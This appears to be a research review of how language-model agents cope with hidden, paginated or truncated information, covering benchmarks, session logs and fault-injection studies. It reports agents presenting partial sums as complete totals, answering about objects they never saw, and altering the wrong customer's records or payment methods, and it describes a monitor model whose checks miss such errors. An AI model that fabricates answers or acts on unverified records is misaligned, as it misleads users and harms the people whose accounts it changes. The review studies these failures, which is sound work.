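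The extra steps that the successful models took are harder to interpret, because the shortest path comes from an oracle that knows the whole map, and nobody without the map could reliably match it. GPT-5 took 76% more steps than the oracle in the medium maze. In Coin Collector, Huang and colleagues ran a systematic search that had to discover both the map and the coin, and it took 75% more moves than a search that knew everything (7.15 against 4.09). The mazes are too different for this to show that GPT-5 searched well, but it does show that not knowing the map can be enough to cause a large gap. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left out conventional search programs, so their results can't show how many of the models' extra steps came from not knowing the map and how many came from poor choices.

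### Some agents do not look

In other tests the missing fact is easy to get, and agents still fail because they don't check. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) uses five tasks, each with a basic version and at least one "perturbed" version, and a limit of 100 steps. The clearest case of hidden information is block stacking, where the agent moves blocks between stacks and can store one block in an inventory. The agent knows the inventory's starting contents in the basic version but has to inspect the inventory to learn them in the perturbed version.

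With Gemini 2.0 Flash and a single target stack, the success rates were:

- LLM3, a method that writes a whole plan and rewrites it from scratch after a failure, fell from 86% to 0%.
- ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, fell from 68% to 22%.
- InfoSeeker, Fang and Ke's own method, fell from 82% to 62%. It prompts the model to plan some information-gathering actions before each attempt at the task.

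All three methods used the same model, so the test measures the model together with the method that prompts it. When Fang and Ke warned the model about the uncertainty, the other two methods improved only a little, LLM3 from 0% to 12% and ReAct from 22% to 28%. Apparently, an agent can be warned that something may be missing and still not look for it.

Fang and Ke's headline result is a gain of 74 percentage points over earlier methods. That figure matches only the robot-arm task, where InfoSeeker scored 80% and a variant of LLM3 that resumes from the last successful action scored 6%. In that task the arm misses every commanded position by the same offset, so the hidden information is about how the actions work rather than what is in the environment. With GPT-4o, the scores on the same task were 22% and 12%. With Gemini, when the agent had to build several stacks, InfoSeeker scored 34% and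 LLM3 36%. Both models are now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones.

### Separating finding from reasoning

An agent can also score low on a search test because it misunderstands the evidence it finds. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates failures to find evidence from failures to understand it by giving the same model evidence from different sources. The benchmark has 994 questions, such as how far apart two objects are, about 72 real indoor scenes. The model starts at one photograph that doesn't show everything it needs, then moves between photographs for up to 40 steps. It keeps the first image and the eight most recent ones.

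The main results cover only the 227 of the 234 episodes in which the shortest route to the evidence takes at most 40 steps. This restriction applies the first condition for fair hiding to each episode.

Liu and colleagues compared each model's own exploration with a random walk of 40 steps and with the shortest route that shows all the required objects. They also repeated the random walk for the proprietary models with only the images the exploring model would have kept. The scores, in percent, were:

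| Model | Own exploration | Random walk, all images | Random walk, recent images | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 67.5 |

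Sol scores highest of the models when they are given the evidence, and Opus scores highest when they have to collect it themselves. The benchmark is designed to detect this change in ranking. All six models score 12 to 32 points lower when they explore than when they are given the images from the shortest route, so they reason much better than their exploration scores suggest. Many weaker models have a different problem. The models trained specifically for spatial tasks scored at most one point higher with images from the shortest route than with no images at all, so better searching would hardly help them.

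Terra's results show that a fair search test can also remove information the agent has already found. Terra scores 6 points below a random walk that keeps every image, but 17 points above one that keeps only recent images. So Terra explores better than at random, but the harness then removes what it found. Terra scored 77.6% on questions when the evidence was still in view and 25.8% when it had dropped out. Opus's score fell only from 87.2% to 83.2%. Whether this loss should count against Terra depends on whether the evaluator also wants to measure memory.

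The benchmark also contains 63 questions about objects that the researchers removed from every available view. No action can reveal these objects, so the first condition fails. The questions are still fair because the agent can correctly answer "cannot determine." But the scoring encourages guessing, since a model earns nothing for declining an answerable question. Opus declined none of the 63 and still got the highest total score, while Terra declined 84% of them. In 37% of its episodes, Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway.

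### What a belief over object locations adds

When a test measures search, an agent can do better by keeping track of where the object could still be. Kumar and colleagues made a hand-written belief available in ALFWorld that does this, and one of their examples shows how much it can help. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has 30 steps to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, in a kitchen with 25 receptacles. The egg starts in the garbage can, where most people wouldn't think to look for it.

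Without the belief, the agent searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners until it ran out of steps. With it, the agent asked where the egg could be and received seven places, each with a probability of 0.14. After five unsuccessful searches it asked again, and two places remained, each with a probability of 0.50. It found the egg in the second and finished the task in 20 steps, not counting its questions about the belief.

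Whether the original task was fair depends on what "can reach" means. The agent could have walked to the garbage can on its first move. But if all the cabinets and drawers start closed, checking all 25 receptacles takes 36 actions, which is more than the limit. Checking the seven places on the list takes only nine actions.

The list was this short because Kumar and colleagues built the game's placement rules into the belief, and ALFWorld never puts an egg in a cabinet or a drawer. So part of the benefit comes from facts the other agent didn't have, not from better tracking of probabilities. They also tested a version that only remembered what the agent had already seen, and it helped less than the full belief. But this version lacked the placement rules too, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

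Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the probabilities. They changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some of their possible places than in others. One group of agents could ask for the possible places with their probabilities, and another got the same places in random order without probabilities. As with the hidden maps in Coin Collector, the information mostly affected the number of steps. Both groups had similar success, but the agents with probabilities needed fewer steps.

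Kumar and colleagues report their overall results as curves of reward against steps used, not as single success rates. The belief helped all three models they tested, but Sonnet 4.6 already solved most ALFWorld tasks without it and gained only a little efficiency. Its gains were much larger in BabyAI, a grid game it had not mastered.

### Is page two part of the test?

Paginated interfaces are the hardest case to judge. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest of 200 products on a website that shows ten per page. Reading everything takes 20 page views, so with a limit of 15 steps the agent can't be sure which is cheapest. If the site can sort by price, one click is enough. The same page size can therefore be fair or unfair, depending on the step limit and what other actions the agent can take.

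Now suppose the budget is large enough. If the site also shows human customers ten products per page, then turning pages is part of shopping there, and an agent that buys the cheapest product on page one has done the job badly. But if the site returned all 200 products and the harness split them into pages to save tokens, the page boundary would disappear in another harness. The agent can still get page two, so the first condition holds, but the score now partly measures how well the agent copes with that harness.

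Many cases combine a real limit with an accident of the test. A shop's programming interface might return ten products by default and up to 100 on request. A programmer would read this in the documentation and ask for 100. If whoever connected the agent to the shop left that option out of the tool's description, the agent has to make ten times as many calls or guess that the option exists. The shop really does limit the page size, but the agent has trouble getting past the limit because of how the test was built.

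## What do agents do when a tool's output is cut off?

Agents seldom ask for the next page of a long result. When the output ends with a notice that it was truncated and advice on getting the rest, they often run a narrower search instead. When there is no such notice, they usually continue as if the output were complete, and many then state a wrong answer as fact.

### Agents rarely ask for page two

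Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined session logs from their own middleware, which connects coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, to seven online services, including project trackers and a code host. The middleware uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and shortens any response that exceeds the agent's token budget. Responses from some tools often exceed it. For example, 37% of requests for epics (large groups of related issues) and 28% of requests for the changes in a merge request returned more than 8,000 tokens. No agent in the logs ever requested the second chunk of a shortened response, although it could have done so by repeating the request with a cursor, which marks where to resume.

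Petrova and colleagues do not report how many responses their middleware shortened, so it is unclear how much this proves. If it shortened 100, a true request rate as high as 3% could still produce no requests, whereas if it shortened 3,000, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. They observed the zero rate only in their own middleware. Two other teams shared statistics on how their coding agents search for files, but these could not be used to confirm the zero rate.

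Reading only the first chunk of a tool's output would do little harm if that chunk usually held what the agent needed. Petrova and colleagues tested whether putting the needed item at the top also helps. For each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they gave five models the text of the issue and a list of candidate files, and asked which file most likely contained the relevant code. The right file came first in 50% of the tasks when the list was in the order an ordinary file search returns, and in 70% to 72% when they sorted it by how many words each path shared with the issue.

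| Model | Accuracy, default order | Accuracy, sorted by keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| gemma4:26b | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 81.8% | 82.5% |

Accuracy changed by less than three points for every model, and it did not always rise. Before the test, Petrova and colleagues predicted a correlation of at least 0.85 between the two quantities. They concluded that it matters whether the first chunk contains the right file, but not where in the chunk the file appears.

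The prompt limits what we can learn from the first half of this test. It instructed the models to ignore the order of the list and to treat a path containing a word from the issue as the strongest clue, which is the same rule the keyword sorting used. A model that follows both instructions doesn't need the sorting. Agents in practical use usually get neither instruction, so order might matter more to them.

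The claim that including the right file decides the outcome is also partly an inference. Every task in the test had the right file among its candidates, and the models were told this in the prompt. In addition, 56 of the 100 tasks had five or fewer candidates, so there was little to cut. The closest thing to a direct test was a flaw in one version of the keyword sorting, which returned an empty list when no path shared a word with the issue. Across the 279 tasks whose right file was among the candidates, this version put that file in the top ten 87.8% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a version that fell back on the default order. The two small models that ran both versions scored 2.5 and 3.5 points lower with the flawed one. Lower scores are expected if inclusion matters, but the difference is only about three tasks out of 100.

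Reading the next page would not have been enough in many other cases. The simulated file search missed the right file in 221 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Petrova and colleagues attribute this to the search itself, since some paths have no word in common with the issue. But the search also stopped at 50 files, and 136 tasks reached that limit, so some of the missing files may have been just past it.

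### After a notice, many agents narrow the search

Kumar and Pandey also looked at what coding agents did after the 518 marked cuts in their 600 published runs. When the harness added advice to the notice, such as searching the file with a particular command, the agent's next action narrowed the request in 76.9% of cases, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases with a bare notice. No agent repeated the identical command, and only one ended its run straight after a notice with advice.

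This suggests that advice helps, but the advice was not randomly assigned. With only 50 bare notices, the true rate behind the 44.0% could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 58%. The two harnesses also use different wording in their markers. If one usually includes advice and the other often doesn't, the comparison is partly between harnesses, or between the kinds of output that each one cuts. Kumar and Pandey also did not check whether the agent found the missing text after narrowing its search.

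The corpus left out runs that reached the iteration limit and runs that ended without any change to the code. An agent that gave up after losing a crucial part of a log would probably have been in one of these groups. This selection partly explains why almost no agents in the corpus quit after a tool's output was cut off.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The simplest explanation for the difference is that Kumar and Pandey counted actions that Petrova and colleagues did not. Petrova and colleagues counted only requests with a cursor, so they would not have counted a new search with a more specific term. If an agent read 50 matches and then searched for something rarer, Kumar and Pandey would count that as a recovery. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Petrova and colleagues describe their agents as going straight on to the next reasoning or editing step.

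The agents may also have differed in how much they needed the missing text. An agent that asks for a list of epics and finds the right one in the first chunk has no reason to read further, but a coding agent that opens a file to fix a function has a strong reason to keep reading if the function was cut off.

A third possibility is that the agents received different signals that something was missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on this. The researchers gave agents requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and varied what the search returned. In the cases that matter here, two reservations matched, so a careful agent would look at the second one or ask the user which to cancel. The table shows how often agents went ahead and acted, across 16 such requests.

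| What the search returned when two records matched | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% to 81% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93% to 100% |

For comparison, the earlier models acted 80% of the time when only one record existed, so the note made no difference to them. The count did, but most of them still opened the second record in fewer than half of their runs, even though doing so took only one more search call. Many could state the correct count when the researchers asked about it separately, so they had the information but didn't use it.

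The three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second record every time the search's count included it. The finding that agents don't ask for more may therefore not hold for newer ones, because Petrova and colleagues' logs come from older agents. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%.

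The recovery rate $r$ in the earlier formula therefore depends on how the tool signals the cut as well as on the model. The same model can have a rate near one when the truncated output includes a count and near zero when nothing marks the cut.

Agents don't always read the saved output, even when the signal comes with instructions. In the geochemistry test by Zhang and colleagues, the table of contents came with line numbers and a hint on how to read each part of the saved report. GPT-5.2 still opened no part of the report in 60% of its runs, GPT-5.1 in 53%, GPT-5.4 in 42% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%. The GPT models had mostly defined the other output file themselves, so they already had a number to answer with.

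When Zhang and colleagues told the GPT models that the report was the authoritative source, the models skipped it in fewer than 2% of runs, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%. When the instruction was to round correctly and mentioned no file, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 skipped the report about as often as before. These results suggest that agents fetch missing text when they have a reason to think they need it. A plausible substitute for the text can remove that reason as effectively as the absence of a truncation notice.

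### Cuts that leave no sign

Real tools often cut off their output without marking the cut. Zhao and colleagues had a language model annotate the source code of 418 lookup tools from MCP servers, agent toolkits and five benchmarks. About two in five of the server and toolkit tools that cap their results give no count, flag or notice when more records exist. For instance, the payment company Stripe includes a "has more" flag in its programming interface, but the tool that lists customers for agents drops it. Most of these caps are at ten records or more, so they don't affect short lists. In the five benchmarks, none of the capped tools gives any sign that more records exist.

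One of those benchmarks is tau-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop. Its tool for looking up customers by name and zip code returns only the first match. This causes no trouble in the released tasks because no two customers share both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 retail tasks and ran 13 of the earlier models on them.

With the same tools, instructions and models, the result depended almost entirely on which customer came first in the database. Agents completed 66.6% of the tasks when the customer making the request came first, about the same as with no second customer (64.7%), but 10.2% when the other customer came first. In that second case, they also changed the wrong person's records or used that person's payment method in 23.2% of conversations, mostly without having questioned whether they had the right account.

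In another version, the simulated user could give a street address that would have identified the right customer. Completion was still only 11.8% when the other customer's record came first, because the agents had no reason to ask for the address. Two of the newest models made changes to the wrong account in about one conversation in five. These models reliably check a second record when a tool's count includes it, but this tool returns no count.

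### Answers built on half the rows

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents report after a tool fails, including when it returns only part of the data. They built a testbed with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, and wrote 30 multi-step tasks. In each faulted run, their software makes one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. For example, the call may be denied permission, time out, or report success but return degraded data. Every task has a second route to the right answer, so an agent that notices the problem can still succeed.

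They ran four agents, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known truth and sorted it into one of three groups:

- correct
- honest failure, meaning that the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result
- fabrication, meaning that it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact

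In one run, the agent had to add up revenue from a table, but a truncated read returned only half of the rows. The agent summed those rows correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, and the agent's only error was claiming that its sum covered all the rows.

Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 17.3% of runs across all nine faults. Partial data had the highest fabrication rate of any fault, both overall and for each of the four agents. When the operating system refused permission, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. DeepSeek-V4 was the most careful agent overall, but its fabrication rate rose from 5.5% across all faults to 27.2% with partial data.

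The 38.3% fabrication rate counts all 324 runs with this fault, but 17 of them never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the query returned a single row. The rate among the other 223 runs was about 56% if none of those 101 ended in fabrication, and lower if some did. The rate when data was actually incomplete or altered is probably between 38% and 56%.

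However, not all of these runs involved truncated output. For web requests, the software apparently rescaled the numbers in the response without changing its length. An altered number may be harder to notice than a missing row, so the rate for truncation alone could be lower.

The type of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explains about 4%. Kaynar and colleagues describe the type of fault as more important, but neither helps much in predicting how a single run will end.

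### Partial data compared with a refusal

Faults differ in many ways besides the data they return, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They kept the task, the tool and the affected call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Each row in the table covers 324 runs, with four agents attempting each of 27 tasks three times.

| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
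|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents were right more often when the tool refused to return any data than when it returned only part of what they asked for, presumably because a refusal led them to look for the data elsewhere and they found it. The share of honest failures hardly changed.

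The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the rates were 37% and 33%, so it often fabricated even when a refusal left it with no data.

Fabrication does not appear to result from agents using up their steps on repeated retries. When a call failed visibly and kept failing, agents that retried it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the affected call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs. Repeating it would have returned the same bad data, so the useful response was to try another tool.

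### Reasoning helps, and an instruction to be honest does not

Kaynar and colleagues tried three changes and reported the effect of each on partial data.

Removing the written reasoning that agents normally produce before each action raised fabrication on partial data from 38% to 52%. Across all faults, the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% and 45.5%), so the reasoning mainly led agents to admit failure instead of giving wrong answers. An agent that writes out its reasoning has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete.

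They then added an instruction to say when data was unavailable and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. This helped when a tool returned an explicit error. After a permission refusal, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. On partial data it went from 38% to 40%, which could be chance. This makes sense, because the $32,000 figure came straight from a tool's output, so reporting it would have seemed to follow the instruction.

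The third change added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agent. It could step in after an error, and a series of checks compared the agent's answer with the tool outputs before the agent submitted it. Across all faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, a drop of about 20 runs out of 324. A version that used only the checks written in code, without the model's judgment of whether the answer addressed the task, scored 40.7%.

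### Why checks against received data miss missing data

The monitor started reviewing steps only after an error appeared, and a tool call that returns a shortened table counts as a success. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

The final checks had a deeper problem. One looked for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs, and another recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent had retrieved. If a table has $n$ rows and the agent receives the first $m$, the agent reports

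$$S_m = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_m$$

The checker adds up the same $m$ rows, also gets $S_m$, and passes the answer. The error is the sum of the other $n-m$ rows, which neither the agent nor the checker received. In the revenue example, that sum is $16,750.

A stronger checking model couldn't reliably tell that a table had been cut off if it saw only the same text, because a shortened table can look exactly like a complete one. It would need a fact from outside that text, such as the number of rows in the full table.

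Zhao and colleagues prove a similar limit for the agent itself. If nothing an agent can look up differs between a case with one matching record and a case with two, it is equally likely to act in both before it asks the user. Extra caution therefore affects both cases equally. To test this, they added a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorized. The models became more hesitant in general but no better at spotting a hidden second record. When there was only one record, most of the earlier models acted less often by more than 20 points. When the search returned only the first match, no model's rate differed by more than 9 points between one record and two.

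### Other fault-injection tests say little about truncation

Few other studies inject faults of this kind. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on problems people had reported in public code repositories. These faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but about 71% of them are explicit errors and none are truncated or partial results. A mix based on reports may also underrepresent silent truncation, because people can report only the problems they notice.

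Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested five agent set-ups on 12 kinds of fault, none of which was a truncated response. The closest was an empty result returned without an error, where the agent should treat the data as missing and not conclude that nothing exists. The agents did so in only 21 of 50 cases. Kaynar and colleagues' agents handled empty results better, possibly because their tasks made it obvious that the data had to exist somewhere.

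Mazumder and Lia also show that the usual remedy for tool failures, having the software retry failed calls automatically, helps much less when a tool silently returns an empty result. With retries, their weakest agent, based on Llama-3.3-70B, went from 3 to 10 successes out of 10 on timeouts, but only from 1 to 2 on silent empty results.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) includes truncated responses as a separate fault, but the test is too small to show their effect. Each type of fault had 80 runs. Agents scored lowest when the number of requests was limited, but that was only 2.5 points below their score with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs. The score also records only whether the agent completed the task, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as a report that data was missing. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are several generations old.

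### Could the agent have known?

Kaynar and colleagues attribute fabrication on partial data mainly to the agent, which accepts the data without questioning it. Zhao and colleagues, however, argue that an agent's behaviour after an unmarked cut "tests the interface more than the agent". In their experiment, the tool that returned only the first match had the same description as the one that returned every match, so an agent that trusted the description had no reason to doubt the result.

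Both can be right, depending on whether the shortened text contains a clue. An agent that asks for revenue in each month of a year and receives six months can see that something is wrong, but one that asks for all orders and receives 40 of 80 may see no sign of the cut. The effect of written reasoning suggests that some of Kaynar and colleagues' cases contained clues, since reasoning can't reveal a cut that leaves no trace. The weak effect of the monitor suggests that many did not.

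An agent that can reach the same data through a second tool could in principle check every result that way, but this would use up steps on every task, including those where nothing was missing. Few users would want an agent to do this for each table it read.

*SSCBench* (2026) distinguishes runs by whether evidence against the faulty result reached the agent, and whether it arrived before the fault influenced the run. Two runs with the same fault and the same wrong answer can differ in this respect. Kaynar and colleagues' rates do not make this distinction, so the 38.3% combines agents that overlooked evidence with agents that never received any.

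## How do scores change when a page or file is shown only in part?

When a harness cut web pages off at about 5,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 7 to 11 percentage points lower than with the full text. But with a good method for choosing what to keep, an agent can score about the same with more than half of the text removed. Weaker models often do better with a short version of a page than with all of it.

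### Why web agents rarely read the whole page

The HTML of a web page contains much more than a visitor sees, including styling, hidden menus and scripts. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports that pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. An agent that read a 100,000-token page at each of 15 steps would process 1.5 million tokens to finish one task. The longest pages would not fit in the 131,072-token context window that Enomoto and colleagues gave the open-weight models in their tests.

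Most web agents therefore read a shortened page. The common methods are:

- **Bottom truncation** keeps the start of the page up to a token limit.
- **An accessibility tree** keeps the elements' roles and labels, such as a button called "Submit", but leaves out most of the styling. It is roughly a tenth as long as the HTML.
- **Keyword retrieval** splits the page into chunks and keeps those that share the most distinctive words with the task. The usual scoring formula is BM25.
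- **Embedding retrieval** has a small model turn the task and each chunk into lists of numbers, and keeps the chunks whose numbers are most similar to the task's.
- **Selection by a second model** gives the page and the task to another language model, usually a cheaper one, which picks the parts to keep.

Harnesses often combine these methods, for example by building an accessibility tree first and truncating it if it is still too long.

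### What a lower cap costs

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same GPT-4.1 agent with a high and a low cap on the length of the accessibility trees it read. If a tree exceeded the cap, the harness cut it from the bottom. The agent was tested on WebArena and on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 routine tasks such as ordering a laptop or filtering a list of incidents.

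| Benchmark | Score, 40,000-token cap | Score, 5,000-token cap | Text removed by the lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena L1 (330 tasks) | 53.6% | 44.5% | 44% |
| WebArena (381 tasks) | 36.5% | 29.1% | 38% |

The higher cap removed nothing on WorkArena and only 2% of the text on WebArena, so its scores are practically the same as those for the full tree. Kerboua and colleagues also give a second pair of figures for WorkArena, 53.0% and 41.8%, which puts the loss there at 9 to 11 points. Each score has a standard error of two to three points, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The low cap also halved the cost of the WorkArena run, from $55.60 to $28.30.

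On WorkArena, the agent lost 44% of the text but only 17% of its successes. If it never recovered missing text or succeeded by guessing, the remaining text contained what it needed in about 83% of the tasks it could solve with the full text. On WebArena, the figure is about 80%.

The same cap could lower a stronger agent's score more. Even with the full tree, GPT-4.1 solved only 15% of WorkArena's sorting tasks and 6% of its filtering tasks, which make up 120 of the 330 tasks. According to Kerboua and colleagues, these tasks typically have long pages, so the tasks most exposed to the cap were ones GPT-4.1 rarely solved even without it.

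### The choice of text matters more than the amount

Kerboua and colleagues compared truncation with the other ways of shortening the tree. The keyword and embedding versions kept up to ten chunks of either 200 or 400 tokens. FocusAgent, their own method, numbers the lines of the tree and uses a second model to choose which ranges to keep. The harness deletes the other lines and leaves a note of how many it removed. GPT-4.1 chose the actions in every case.

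| How the harness shortened the tree | Text removed | Score on WorkArena L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not shortened | 0% | 53.6% |
| Bottom truncation at 5,000 tokens | 44% | 44.5% |
| Keywords, 200-token chunks | 56% | 45.8% |
| Keywords, 400-token chunks | 32% | 53.3% |
| Embeddings, 200-token chunks (two models) | 54% | 42.4% and 44.8% |
| Embeddings, 400-token chunks (two models) | 30–31% | 46.4% and 53.0% |
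| FocusAgent, lines chosen by Qwen3-8B | 60% | 43.9% |
| FocusAgent, lines chosen by GPT-5-mini | 61% | 53.2% |

GPT-5-mini removed 61% of the text with almost no drop in the agent's score, but when Qwen3-8B removed 60%, the agent did no better than with bottom truncation. On WebArena, the agent scored 39.6% with GPT-5-mini's selections and 32.3% with GPT-4.1-mini's, compared with 36.5% for the nearly complete tree. The 3.1-point gain with GPT-5-mini is small enough to be due to chance.

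The instructions to the selecting model seem to matter too. On the 114 WebArena tasks that use a Reddit-like forum, the score was 52.6% when GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to keep lines it was unsure about, and 39.5% when it was instructed only to select the relevant lines. With so few tasks, the size of this gap is quite uncertain.

Word overlap with the task description is a weak guide to which page elements an agent needs. In one WorkArena task, the agent creates a user account and has to choose the date format "dd/MM/yyyy" from a list, but that option shares no words with the task description. Enomoto and colleagues found that keyword retrieval missed the option even when it kept 500 elements, and that embedding retrieval had to keep at least 100 to include it.

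Embedding retrieval also had trouble on WebLinx, a collection of recorded browsing sessions. In *From Context to Action*, Tiwary, Dongre and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval in settings that the training data did not cover, such as new websites. The right element was among the ten highest-ranked only 53% of the time, so an agent shown only those ten could not have picked it in the other 47% of cases. Cutting each element's description to 100 tokens hardly changed the result (52.4% compared with 52.9%).

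### How a missing button traps an agent

Kerboua and colleagues examined 15 WorkArena tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the full tree but failed when GPT-4.1-mini chose the lines. In 12 of them, the agent ran out of steps. In one, it had to order an iPad mini in a particular colour and storage size. The selected lines included the product but not the "Preview" button that opens these options. The agent kept scrolling to look for them, and 11 of its 15 actions were repeats.

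The note about removed lines did not help, because the agent had no action for retrieving them. The selecting model received the task and the current page but not the agent's earlier actions, so if the page stayed the same, the model would probably leave out the same button again.

The overall score fell by only about seven tasks, so the agent must have completed about eight others that it had failed with the full tree. Some of the changes in both directions are probably random, because an agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task.

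With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the main model, there were 18 such failures. Four were on questions about the highest or lowest value in a chart, which the agent had answered in one step when it could see the full tree. The selecting model left out the text descriptions attached to the chart, which contained the values. The agent then searched other pages until it ran out of steps.

### Finding the elements a task depends on

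Fully testing every way of shortening pages is slow. Enomoto and colleagues needed 232 hours of running time to test 11 methods at 32 settings on just 33 WorkArena tasks. They developed a shortcut that identifies the parts of a page an agent needs and checks whether each method keeps them.

They call such a group of parts a Minimal Failure Set. It is the smallest set of elements whose removal makes the agent fail. An "element" here can be a tag, a piece of text or a single attribute, such as the value stored in a form field. Finding the exact set would mean testing every possible combination of elements on the page, so they approximated it:

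1. They collected successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1. At each step, the agent also listed the elements that were relevant to its action.
2. They returned to one step of a run, removed all the listed elements from the page and let the agent continue. If it failed twice, they kept the list as a candidate set, with six or seven elements on average.
3. They shrank the set by putting groups of elements back. If the agent still failed with a group back on the page, that group was not needed to explain the failure, and they dropped it from the set. They repeated this with smaller groups until putting back any single remaining element would have stopped the failure.
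4. For each method of shortening pages, they calculated the share of cases in which the shortened page kept the whole set. This share is the method's coverage.

On WorkArena, step 3 used a quicker check that didn't require the agent to finish the task each time. A test counted as a failure if the agent repeated its wrong action from step 2. On WebLinx, which scores one action at a time, a failure meant a poor score on that action.

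If $H$ is the original page, $R(H)$ the shortened page and $\hat{X}$ the approximate set, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } \hat{X} \subseteq R(H)}{\text{number of cases}}$$

In the date-format example, the set had four elements: the tag and identifier of the drop-down list, and the value and text of the option "dd/MM/yyyy". A method that kept only three of them would get no credit for that case.

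| | WorkArena L1 | WebLinx |
|---|---|---|
| Runs collected | 99 | 900 |
| Successful runs | 63 | 329 |
| Steps tested | 321 | 129 |
| Final sets | 59 | 42 |
| Average elements per set | 1.93 | 1.50 |
| Sets with a single element | 80% | 71% |

Only 81 of the 321 WorkArena steps produced a candidate set, so at most steps, removing everything the agent had called relevant did not reliably make it fail. The page may have offered another way to do the same thing. When a removal did cause failure, removing a single element was usually enough.

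### Does coverage predict success?

Enomoto and colleagues compared coverage with the success rates of two other models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, across the 32 settings. The correlation was 0.94 on WorkArena and 0.86 on WebLinx, and the rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.71. The amount of text a method keeps, which tends to raise both coverage and success, does not explain the result, because the rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.79 after they controlled for it. Calculating coverage for every WorkArena setting took 48 minutes.

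They also split WorkArena's task types into two random groups 50 times, each time measuring coverage on one group and success on the other. The rank correlation between coverage and success averaged 0.84, so the sets seem to reflect ServiceNow pages in general, not only the tasks they came from.

They then used coverage as a target for improving a short pruning program. A language model revised the program repeatedly to keep as many of the sets as possible while cutting pages to at most a fifth of their length. It ended up keeping all buttons, links and form fields, along with text that shares words with the task. With Qwen3.5-122B as the agent:

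- The full HTML gave a success rate of 48.5%.
- The program kept 18% of the HTML and gave 40.9%.
- Keyword retrieval kept 24% and gave about 12%.

With only 33 tasks, the difference between the program and the full HTML could be due to chance, but the difference between the program and keyword retrieval is too large for that. Keyword retrieval did almost as well as the full tree in Kerboua and colleagues' test, but there it kept 68% of a text that was already compact. The program was trained on the same 33 task types, though with different details, so it might do worse on another website.

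### What the sets leave out

The sets come only from successful runs, so they include nothing from tasks that none of the three models solved, which may well be the tasks that depend on the most text. They also miss elements that an agent would need only if it succeeded by a different route from those in the recorded runs.

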